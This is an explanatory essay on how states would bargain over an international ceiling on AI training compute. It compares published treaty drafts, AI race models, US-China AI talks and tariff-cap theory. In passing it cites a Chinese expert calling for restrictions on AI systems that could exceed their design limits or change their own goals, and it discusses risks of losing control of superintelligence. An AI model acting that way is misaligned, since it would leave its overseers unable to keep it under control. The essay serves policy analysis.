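# Why states prefer an AI training limit set just above their own plans

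## The single number states would bargain over

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could limit how much computation a developer may use to train one AI model. Several groups of researchers and advocates have drafted such agreements because they worry that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe. Under these drafts, developers could train models with little or no restriction below a set amount of computation, but training above it would be forbidden or require a licence. Governments that wanted the treaty would have to agree on that single number, despite having different plans for their own AI industries.

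Bargaining theory suggests that each state may prefer a training limit slightly above the largest model it expects its developers to train. A limit far above the state's own plans would do little to restrain its rivals, and a limit below those plans would keep it from training a model it wanted. This prediction rests on theory and on treaties in other fields, because no official negotiation over such a number has come to light.

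A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. Its size in these drafts is the total number of FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer chip. The totals are enormous, so people write them as powers of ten, where 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros and 10^25 is ten times as much. The ceiling is the number a treaty sets, whether the treaty bans training above it or only requires a licence.

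A developer can work out the size of a run from the design of the model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would then need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer can also multiply the number of chips by their speed and by the time they run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at full speed.

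### Why the drafts count computation

A treaty would ideally limit AI capability, because that is what people fear. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence until it can be done safely, drafted an example treaty that limits training FLOP instead. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why. Nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate the FLOP total before they start, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. FLOP also tracks the cost of training and, reasonably well, capability.

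A limit on training computation has a serious weakness, because better data or algorithms let a developer get a more capable model out of fewer FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and adds that the recent trend looks much faster. Even at the threefold rate, a limit left unchanged for two years would by then permit models as capable as those that needed nine times the limit at signing. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well. Computation used after the main training stage, or while the model is answering questions, makes the limit a still less reliable guide to capability, and negotiators would also have to agree on which computation counts.

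Checking from outside also has limits, because small data centres are hard to identify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how inspectors might find data centres that a state has not declared. Satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites have the same cooling equipment as hotels and supermarkets, and a 100-chip facility fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building.

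The choice of limit affects how easily a violation could be hidden. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in just over a day but would need about three years to reach 10^27. A violator of the lower limit could therefore use a site that satellites would probably miss.

Other measures have been harder to share between developers. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI offered "perplexity", which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as the nearest thing to a model's IQ. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Two governments could hardly write a common limit in a unit their developers measure differently.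 FLOP counts have ambiguities too, but they start from something physical that both sides can inspect.

### Bans, licences and the published range

Koopmanschap and Barten separate strict thresholds, above which an agreement prohibits training, from regulated ones, above which it requires a licence or monitoring. Suppose a developer plans a training run 20% larger than the treaty's threshold. If the threshold is strict, the developer must shrink the run or drop it, but if the run only needs a licence, the developer applies, waits, perhaps admits inspectors, and may well train the model as planned. A state therefore still has a reason to want a regulated threshold set above its developers' plans, but a weaker one than if the threshold were strict.

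A licensing threshold constrains states less than a ban does, but how much less depends on who grants the licences and how often they refuse. MIRI's draft requires developers to declare any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval in advance, and it lets the governing body pause a run after it starts. A state that expected refusals would regard 10^22 FLOP almost as a ban, while one that expected routine approval would object to little besides the delay and the disclosure.

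Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, only four of which give a number for the training limit. The other four deal with verification and leave the threshold open. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft by Scher and colleagues (2025), sets the lowest strict ceiling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), sets the next lowest. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) share the highest. Some of these four also limit the speed of a computing cluster, in FLOP per second.

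| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on training above | Ban on clusters faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The strict ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. In the three proposals that have both kinds of threshold, the lower threshold is a hundredth of the upper one.

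The speed limits can matter more than they appear to. A cluster running at the limit that Miotti and colleagues propose would take about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would constrain a developer in a hurry long before the ceiling did. At Aguirre's limit, the same run would take under four months. Treating a treaty as a single number is therefore a simplification, but a useful one for working out what each side wants.

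### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI deliberately set its strict ceiling below the leading models of the day. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and describes both as near the frontier but not at it. A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. MIRI pairs a run of that size with 1,000 chips, and a run of 10^26 FLOP with 100,000.

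These figures give a sense of scale, but they do not measure the largest training runs of 2026. Both models are openly available, and outsiders have much less information about closed models. The growth of training runs is clearer than their current size. MIRI regards data-centre investment as consistent with a massive increase in training computation within a couple of years.

The case for a limit of 10^24 FLOP starts from the fact that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research unaided. MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe, and it accepts that a limit set too low would waste a great deal of value.

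Scaling laws, the usual forecasting tool, describe an observed relationship between the FLOP in a training run and the model's error in predicting text. That error has no meaning for policy until someone ties it to a real-world ability, and the tests that might do so are hard to design. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly.

MIRI points to signs that existing models may already be close to dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models could substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and anecdotal evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research inside those companies. MIRI therefore recommends caution, which it compares to braking in fog when there is a cliff somewhere ahead. Since it imagines the agreement taking effect a year or two later, it also expects a training run of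 10^24 FLOP to yield a more capable model by then.

Some considerations favor a higher number. Inspectors would notice 100,000 chips far more easily than 1,000, though MIRI admits that it gave this little weight. Monitoring begins only at 10^22 because MIRI also wanted to spare hobbyists and ordinary computer users. The draft softens the ceiling further by letting people keep using models trained before the agreement, and it would permit exemptions for safety evaluations and medical technology. MIRI calls its figures a best guess, and the parties could change the thresholds later.

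MIRI has no training plans that a ceiling below the frontier would block, so its reasoning does not account for any. A government could accept the whole argument about risk and still hesitate, because a ceiling of 10^24 would stop its developers from repeating runs that companies in both China and the United States have already completed. The other three numerical proposals also come from outside government. The four proposals presumably differ because they reflect different views of the danger and of what a treaty is for, so the published range is a poor guide to what states would ask for.

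### Whose plans a government would defend

The largest models are usually trained by companies rather than governments, and companies change their schedules. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that the company could extend it if progress on safety and security was disappointing. He considered six weeks a long time because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

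An American negotiator who had collected the companies' schedules in October would have needed to collect them again in December, even if the delay did not change the size of the run. A ceiling applies for a period of years, and the state cares about its planned run, the largest run it expects its developers to carry out in that period. When a company changes a run's date, the run can move into or out of the period, so the state's plan is partly a forecast about firms it does not control.

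Rival governments' actions can also change the forecast. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026. A Chinese developer that had counted on renting such chips abroad might have to plan a smaller run, and Beijing's preferred ceiling could shift with it.

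### Where official talks stand

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of wider trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the November agenda covers best practices for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgment in command.

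The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent later said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The governments had also confirmed a further AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place.

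The published accounts of these meetings cover incidents, testing and human control, but not a ceiling on training computation. An official could still have proposed one privately or in another forum. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

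DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* covers a Hong Kong forum where Chinese experts rejected calls from OpenAI and Anthropic to slow AI development. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions to target systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, rather than AI development in general. He and his colleagues do not speak for the government, but a general ceiling on training is close to the kind of rule he argued against.

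According to UA.News's summary of his 30 November essay, Amodei said one option for Congress was to cap by law the computation companies use to advance AI. He preferred a rule tied to capability, which would forbid companies to train or deploy models past a certain level without matching safeguards. He gave no figure for either and left the thresholds to the regulator.

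## How a state's training plans shape the limit it prefers

Amodei could leave the number to a regulator, but two governments negotiating a ceiling would have to agree on one. Each would weigh how much the ceiling would restrict its own developers against how much it would restrict the other side's. A model with two states and one formula shows how their training plans affect the ceiling each prefers. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any country's plans.

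### Two states, one ceiling

Suppose state A expects its developers' largest training run under the treaty to use 10^27 FLOP, while state B expects 10^26. A is the leading state because its planned run is larger, and B is the trailing state. The lowest ceiling under discussion is 10^24. From here on, these numbers are given as exponents, so A plans 27, B plans 26, and the ceiling T can be 24 or higher. Each extra unit means ten times as much computation.

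Each state trains up to its plan or the ceiling, whichever is lower. It benefits from its own training and suffers from its rival's, which might bring a military or commercial advantage:

payoff = a × min(own plan, T) − d × min(rival's plan, T)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. A state gains a from each additional unit of its own training and loses d from each additional unit of its rival's. If a = 1 and d = 0.8, the state thinks a tenfold increase in its rival's run is 80% as bad as a tenfold increase in its own run is good.

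| d | State | Payoff at T = 24 | Payoff at T = 26 | Payoff at T = 27 | Best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 27 or higher |
| 0.8 | B | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 26 |
| 1.2 | A | −4.8 | −5.2 | −4.2 | 27 or higher |
| 1.2 | B | −4.8 | −5.2 | −6.4 | 24 |
| 2 | A | −24 | −26 | −25 | 24 |
| 2 | B | −24 | −26 | −28 | 24 |

A payoff is meaningful only relative to the others in its row. A ceiling of 27 has the same effect as no treaty, since neither state planned to go higher.

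When d = 0.8, a ceiling of 26 lets B train everything it planned and holds A to the same size, so B's payoff is 26 − 0.8 × 26 = 5.2. If the ceiling rises to 27, B's training stays at 26 but A's grows to 27, and B's payoff drops to 4.4. If the ceiling falls to 24, both states train two units less. B loses 2 from its own reduction and gains only 1.6 from A's, so its payoff drops to 4.8.

The same reasoning works for any values of a and d. Below 26, raising the ceiling lets both states train more, so each gains a and loses d. Between 26 and 27, only A trains more, so A gains a and B loses d. Above 27, raising the ceiling changes nothing for either state.

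### Why the trailing state cares more about the exact number

B's ideal ceiling, the one it would choose alone, is its own plan whenever d is smaller than a. A ceiling at that level restrains only B's rival. At d = 0.8, B loses 0.8 for each unit the ceiling is too high and 0.2 for each unit it is too low.

Under the formula, B's ideal limit is exactly the size of its planned training run. B has a reason to ask for a slightly higher limit only if it is unsure how large that run will be.

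The leading state's preferred limit is much less definite. A loses if the ceiling falls just below 10^27, but it is indifferent between ceilings of 10^27, 10^28 and 10^30 because B will stop at 10^26 anyway. The model therefore predicts the lowest ceiling A would happily accept, but not how much higher A might go. A government in this position could propose 10^30 just because its negotiators prefer round numbers.

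A has a reason to care how high the ceiling is if B might overtake it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B's developers will be able to train at 28. Raising the ceiling from 27 to 28 would then lower A's expected payoff by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 with no benefit to A, so A's ideal ceiling becomes exactly 27. This preference is weak, and A would presumably give it up for a small concession elsewhere.

A state with a comfortable lead today could become easier to catch during a long agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and learns from both the leader's discoveries and its own research. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely, because there is less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. But chips keep accumulating while both countries pause, and after two years of a mutual pause, a follower that resumed work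 would catch up in under six months. These figures depend on the scenario's assumed growth rates, but a leading state that signs a ceiling for several years would have to consider the same possibility.

### When fear of the rival is stronger

At d = 1.2, B's preferred ceiling moves from its own plan to 24, because B loses 1 for each unit of training it gives up but avoids 1.2 of harm from A's training. Compared with no treaty, a ceiling of 24 cuts B's training by two units and A's by three.

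A loses more than it gains from the same ceiling. It gives up three units, a loss of 3, to take two away from B, a gain of 2.4, so it still prefers 27 or higher. A prefers the lower ceiling only when d exceeds 1.5, the ratio of the three units it gives up to the two that B gives up. At d = 2 both states want 24, far from either state's plan.

Once d is above 1, a compromise between 24 and 27 is bad for A, and could easily be the ceiling A likes least. A ceiling of 26, for example, makes A cut its planned run to a tenth without restraining B at all, so A ranks it below both 24 and 27. A's preferences therefore have two peaks, but many simple ways of settling on a number assume that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each party has one best value and likes other values less the further they are from it.

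These results depend partly on simplifications in the formula. B prefers 24, the lowest limit proposed, only because it values every unit equally, and it would prefer 22 if that were available. A real government would probably lose more from giving up small, useful models than from giving up the last tenfold increase at the top, so it might prefer a limit somewhere between the lowest proposal and its plan.

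The result for A, the leading state, also depends on the choice of scale. If payoffs were measured in FLOP instead of powers of ten, B would still switch at d = 1, but A would not switch until d was about 10, because it would be giving up roughly ten times as much training as B. The result for B, the trailing state, is therefore more reliable.

Nobody has measured d for any government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials would have a high d and would race without a treaty. Under a treaty that reliably held their rival back, their fear of falling behind would instead be a reason to want a very low ceiling.

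### Danger from a state's own runs

The argument so far assumes that a state's own training only benefits it. The drafts rest on the view that training can also do harm, and the limit a state prefers depends partly on who would suffer if a training run went wrong.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of the race, developers that skip safety procedures move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains and leaves others unharmed. In the two-state model, such a danger only lowers the value of a state's own training. If it lowers that value by 0.3 per unit, each unit of B's training is worth 0.7 to B, less than the 0.8 B loses from each unit of A's training, so B's ideal ceiling drops from 26 to 24. A still prefers 27, and would until d passed 1.05.

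A shared danger can lead both states to prefer a lower ceiling. Suppose both governments believe that any run above 25, whoever carries it out, creates a risk of catastrophe that lowers each government's payoff by h, and that a second such run adds nothing to the risk. With d back at 0.8, B gets 5.0 from a ceiling of 25 and 5.2 − h from a ceiling of 26, so it prefers 25 when h exceeds 0.2. A gets 5.0 from a ceiling of 25 and 6.2 − h from a ceiling of 27, so it prefers 25 only when h exceeds 1.2.

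B may still plan a run of 26. If it held back alone, it would lose a unit of training and still face all the danger from A's run. So a government can sincerely plan a training run that it would like a treaty to forbid. Anyone who guessed B's ideal ceiling from its plans would guess too high.

Some models of the race imply that shared danger hardly affects behaviour. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the possible catastrophe does not affect the decision whether to wait or deploy. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates the payoffs behind this result. The leader receives most of the prize and pays for the investment, while the follower receives a smaller share. Racing becomes worthwhile when the leader's payoff is at least as large as the follower's. Both payoffs include the same expected loss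 from a disaster, so it cancels in the comparison. Players may then race for a prize that is not worth the risk, a situation Tan calls the "Suicide Region".

When governments choose a ceiling, they compare a world in which somebody trains above 25 with one in which nobody does. Only the first carries the risk of catastrophe, so the loss does not cancel out of the comparison. A catastrophe can therefore affect the limit a state wants even if it has no effect on whether the state races, as long as the state expects the limit to bind everyone.

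### Better algorithms and scarcer chips

Suppose new algorithms make every training run as capable as a run ten times its size used to be. If both states have the algorithms, each benefits from gaining one unit of capability and is harmed by its rival's gain of one unit. Each state's payoff changes by the same amount, a − d, under every ceiling, so neither state's ideal ceiling moves.

The amount of computation at which models become dangerous falls over time. If it fell threefold each year, the rate MIRI cites, it would drop to about a ninth of its starting level in two years. A government worried about catastrophe would want to lower its limit in the same proportion, while a government that chose its limit to fit its training plans would see no reason to change it.

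Developers could also use the improvement to build the model they had in mind with fewer chips. Their planned runs would then shrink, and B's ideal ceiling would fall too under the original formula. The growth in data-centre investment suggests that developers would train something bigger instead, but this remains an open question.

Falling training costs create a separate difficulty for whoever enforces the limit. *Certified Safe* (2024) projected that the cost of training a model as capable as one at a regulatory threshold would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028, and to below $100,000 before 2030. A regulator would want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to keep covering every dangerous model. Treaty members would face both pressures as well as those from their own plans.

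A chip shortage changes preferences more directly. Suppose export restrictions cut B's planned run from 26 to 25, and B expects them to last as long as the treaty. At d = 0.8, B's ideal ceiling falls to 25. A has less to gain from a treaty, because a ceiling of 24 would now cut B's run by only one unit while cutting A's by three. A would accept that ceiling only if d exceeded 3, twice the previous threshold. If the United States is A and China is B, American chip controls could lead China to want a lower ceiling and make the United States less interested in having one.

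Gan finds that a leader can pause for longer without losing its place when the follower is weaker, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's discoveries lengthens it to 14.9. But Gan's leader has a reason to pause because development itself is dangerous, whereas A cares only about getting ahead of B and keeping B down, so a weaker B gives it less reason to accept any limit. A government with both concerns might become either more or less willing to accept a limit if its rival ran short of chips.

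### How this compares with published race models

Treaty drafts based on a ceiling go back at least to Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), but models of AI races are mostly about whether the players will hold back at all. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie list "binary actions" among the limitations of their analysis of whether agreements would be stable.

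The best-known race model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), has no ceiling either. Each team has a level of capability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and the less safety it kept, the more likely that AI is to cause a disaster.

The nearest thing to d in this model is "enmity", which measures how much a team minds another team's success. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and capability varies over the same range as safety, each gives up half its safety at an enmity of 1, so the chance of disaster is 50%. At 0.5 both keep full precautions and there is no chance of disaster.

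In Armstrong and colleagues' model, hostility makes the race more dangerous, whereas in the two-state model it makes a low ceiling more attractive. These results are compatible because Armstrong and colleagues calculate what a hostile team does when it can control only itself, while a ceiling would also restrict its rival.

The two-state model is harder to reconcile with *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, two states, the Frontrunner and the Laggard, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a state races and wins, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. The important quantity is the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely.

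Their formulas give the two states different thresholds for pausing when one is more capable. Suppose the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and the Frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The Frontrunner would then pause, even against a racing rival, once the harm from losing control reached about 1.35 times the benefit of a safe win. The Laggard would not join the pause until the harm reached about 3.6 times the benefit. Between those thresholds, the Laggard races alone, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. When the two states are equally capable, their thresholds are the same, and a mutual pause can hold once the harm reaches about 1.6 times the benefit.

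In that model the state that is behind resists restraint, while in the two-state model the state that is ahead does. The results differ mainly because a pause preserves the Frontrunner's lead and a ceiling of 24 eliminates A's. The loss of A's lead depends on an unstated assumption in the payoff formula, which counts only the runs that take place under the treaty. In practice developers would probably keep the models they already had, as MIRI's draft allows.

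Suppose A already has a model trained at 26 and B has one trained at 25. A ceiling of 24 would leave both where they are, with A one unit ahead. At d = 1.2, B gets −6.2 from a ceiling of 24, −5.2 from 26 and −6.4 from 27, so it again prefers a ceiling at its own plan, 26. A gets −4.0, −5.2 and −4.2 from the same ceilings, so A is now the state that prefers 24. However much B fears A, it will still prefer 26, because no ceiling can remove the model A already has.

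This change supports the prediction that a trailing state will want a limit near its own plan. The earlier result, that enough fear pushes such a state towards the lowest limit available, holds only if the treaty erases the leader's advantage. A ceiling at B's plan would also let B finish its planned run while its rival stops, which an all-or-nothing pause would not, so a government that refused a pause might still accept a ceiling.

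Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, use payoffs that closely resemble those of the two-state model. They study two firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The logarithm of each firm's profit is a positive constant times its own capability minus a smaller positive constant times its rival's. These constants correspond to a and d with d less than a, so their model excludes the case in which fear of the rival is the stronger motive.

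The model also includes a safety threshold that rises steadily over time, and both firms risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced one is above it. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. If two firms start together at the threshold, no equilibrium keeps them at its pace forever. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both possible, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. In the restrained equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may wait for it. The burden falls on the leader, as it would under a ceiling set at the trailing state's plan. But the threshold is set outside the game, so neither firm can influence it.

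*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to describing a negotiated limit. In its model, three laboratories decide what share of their computing capacity to spend on making models more capable. Without a common rule, they choose 50% and take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75%, which the scenario assumes, to about 4%.

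The laboratories Gan describes are alike, so they have no reason to disagree about where to set the limit. The rule also limits a share of each laboratory's computing rather than a total amount, so a laboratory with more chips could still train a larger model. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 does not limit even that share.

| Model | What each player chooses | Who bears a disaster | Numerical ceiling on training |
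|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to give up | Every team | None |
| *To regulate or not* | Safe or unsafe development | The unsafe developer | None |
| Tan | When to deploy | Every player | None |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | Both states | None |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed of development | Both firms | None, but safety sets a moving threshold |
| Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* | Pause or advance | Both countries | None, though it tests domestic limits on risk and research |
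| Gan, *Prizes* | Share of computing for research | Every laboratory | A common share, not a total |

*Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how a foreign rival changes the limit a leading country prefers. Without a rival, the best common rule for the country's laboratories would allow only 0.06% of their computing to go into capability research. If a rival ignored the rule, that limit would let it overtake the leader after about 14 months. The limit that minimises global risk and the harm from delay while keeping the leader ahead is then 2.5%, about forty times higher, and the leader needs the increase only because the rule does not bind its rival.

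## Why the preferred limit sits above the plan, and by how much

In the two-state model, the trailing state's ideal ceiling was exactly the size of its planned run, but a real government can only forecast that size. Its companies might raise more money than expected or find a way to use more chips, and the treaty would still hold them to the limit their government signed. A ceiling above the forecast protects against this, but it also gives a rival extra room.

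### The headroom rule

Suppose a state is deciding whether to ask for a slightly higher limit. Let p be the chance that its own largest run will fit under the current limit, and q the chance that its rival would use any extra room. As before, a is the state's gain from one more unit (a power of ten) of its own training, and d is its loss from one more unit of its rival's.

Raising the ceiling by 0.01 units is worth 0.01 × a to the state if the old ceiling would have cut its run short, which has a probability of 1 − p. It costs the state 0.01 × d if the rival trains more as a result, which has a probability of q. The government should keep raising the ceiling until the expected gain has fallen to the expected loss:

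a × (1 − p) = d × q, so p = 1 − dq/a

At the ideal ceiling, the chance that the plan fits underneath is 1 − dq/a. A shop deciding how many newspapers to order faces the same problem, because it loses sales if it orders too few and throws papers away if it orders too many.

Suppose a = 1, d = 0.8, and the size of the run, measured in powers of ten, is normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.3. The run then has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between half and twice the forecast. If q is 0.125, dq/a is 0.1, so the government wants a 90% chance that its run will fit under the ceiling. That requires a ceiling 1.28 standard deviations above the forecast, or 0.38 powers of ten, which is about 2.4 times the planned run. If q is 0.5, the government wants only a 60% chance, and its ideal ceiling is about 1.2 times the planned run.

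| Chance the rival uses extra room (q) | Chance the plan should fit (p) | Ceiling as a multiple of the plan, standard deviation 0.15 | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 90% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.625 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

A closer rival therefore reduces the headroom, while greater uncertainty increases it only when q is below 0.625. When q is above 0.625, the preferred limit is below the forecast, and greater uncertainty lowers it further.

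This is a problem for the prediction that every state will want a limit slightly above its plan. In the original example, A's planned run is ten times B's, so A would almost certainly benefit from any extra room near B's plan, while B would benefit only if its own run turned out to be that large. With q close to 1 and d at 0.8, B's ideal limit is therefore only 0.56 times its own forecast. A trailing state like B wants headroom only if d is less than half of a, meaning it cares more than twice as much about its own progress as about its rival's.

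The rule gives a clearer answer for the leading state, A, which was indifferent between all high ceilings when it faced no threat from the state behind it. If A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will be able to train up to whatever ceiling is set, A's ideal ceiling is about 2.6 times its plan.

That result assumes that q stays the same however high the ceiling is within the relevant range. The assumption suits a rival that might leap ahead, perhaps because it has a secret programme or finds a new supply of chips, but not one whose run is simply likely to be smaller. If B's run had the same spread as A's around a forecast one-tenth as large, B's chance of using extra room would shrink faster than A's chance of needing it as the ceiling rose, and A would never find a ceiling too high.

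The example also assumes that the rival's use of extra room is independent of the state's own plan. The formula would give the same ceiling without this assumption, because it only adds gains and losses. But if a rival's large run did more harm when the state's own run was small, a government would need to know whether the two were likely to happen together.

### How long the headroom lasts

If the treaty is to last several years, the government must forecast several years of growth before it adds any headroom. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this growth continued and a treaty outlasted the period its members had planned for, headroom of 1.2 times would last less than six weeks, headroom of 2.4 times about six and a half months, and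 headroom of ten times about 17 months.

Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth. Across that range, headroom of 2.4 times lasts about six to eight months. Growth could also slow, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising only 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grew at that rate, the same headroom would last almost a year.

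The length of the treaty affects the preferred limit much more than the headroom a state wants as insurance. If the largest training run grows fivefold each year, it will be 125 times bigger after three years, so a state that wanted headroom of 2.4 times at the end of a three-year treaty would have to ask for a limit about 300 times its largest run at signing. A limit that high would not restrain a developer on the expected path at any point. If the parties set a new limit every year, the state could ask for 12 times its largest run instead, and probably less, since one year is easier to forecast than three.

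The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The highest ceiling in the published drafts, 10^27, is only twice that, and training runs growing fivefold a year would reach it in about five months. Some developer may already have passed that ceiling without saying so.

### Why governments agree on maximum tariffs

The closest developed theory concerns tariffs. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to exceed a stated maximum tariff on each imported product. They often charge less, and economists call the gap between the maximum and the tariff a government charges "overhang".

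Overhang is puzzling if the purpose of a trade agreement is to lower tariffs. When a large country taxes an import, foreign sellers have to accept a lower price, so the country gains partly at their expense. Governments that ignore this harm set tariffs too high. They can all benefit by agreeing to lower them, but a maximum above the current tariff does not require any reduction.

Governments prefer a maximum tariff above the one they plan to charge because they do not know what they will need. An industry that competes with imports may later press for protection, and only its own government will know how strong that pressure is. The agreement cannot simply allow a higher tariff whenever a government reports strong pressure, because every government would then report it. A maximum requires no reports, since each government charges the tariff it prefers, up to the maximum.

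Bagwell and Staiger showed in 2005 that a maximum of this kind can be better for the members jointly than a fixed tariff. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, worked out when no other arrangement could do better. In a broad range of cases, this holds if strong pressure is at least as likely as weak pressure and governments cannot pay each other for concessions. The best maximum is then sometimes higher than the tariff a government charges, so overhang is part of a well-designed agreement.

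In their model, an agreement can also require wasteful paperwork for high tariffs, so that only governments under strong pressure would set them. Under similar conditions, the best agreement does not require it. But Bagwell found in an earlier paper that a simple maximum was not best when pressure could take only two values. It might not be best for AI either, since a developer's plans may depend on whether one huge data centre is finished in time.

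The theory involves a trade-off between flexibility and commitment. A higher maximum lets a government respond to real pressure, but also lets it do more harm to its trading partners. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) gives a formula for the best maximum in a world of two countries. The table applies it to an invented case in which, at the same price, the foreign country supplies three times as much of the product relative to its size as the importer does. The importer's government values its own producers' income at up to 50% more than anyone else's, and every value in that range is equally likely.

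| Importer's share of the two-country economy | Tariff it would charge without an agreement | Best maximum tariff | How often its tariff is below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5% to 38% | 29% | 78% of the time |
| One fifth | 9% to 41% | 23% | 50% of the time |
| One third | 14% to 45% | 14% | Never |

A small importer has little effect on world prices, so its partners lose little by letting its maximum tariff exceed the one it charges. A larger importer does more harm with the same tariff and is tempted to charge more, so its maximum should be lower and its overhang smaller. Once the importer has a third of the economy, the best maximum is so low that the government always charges it.

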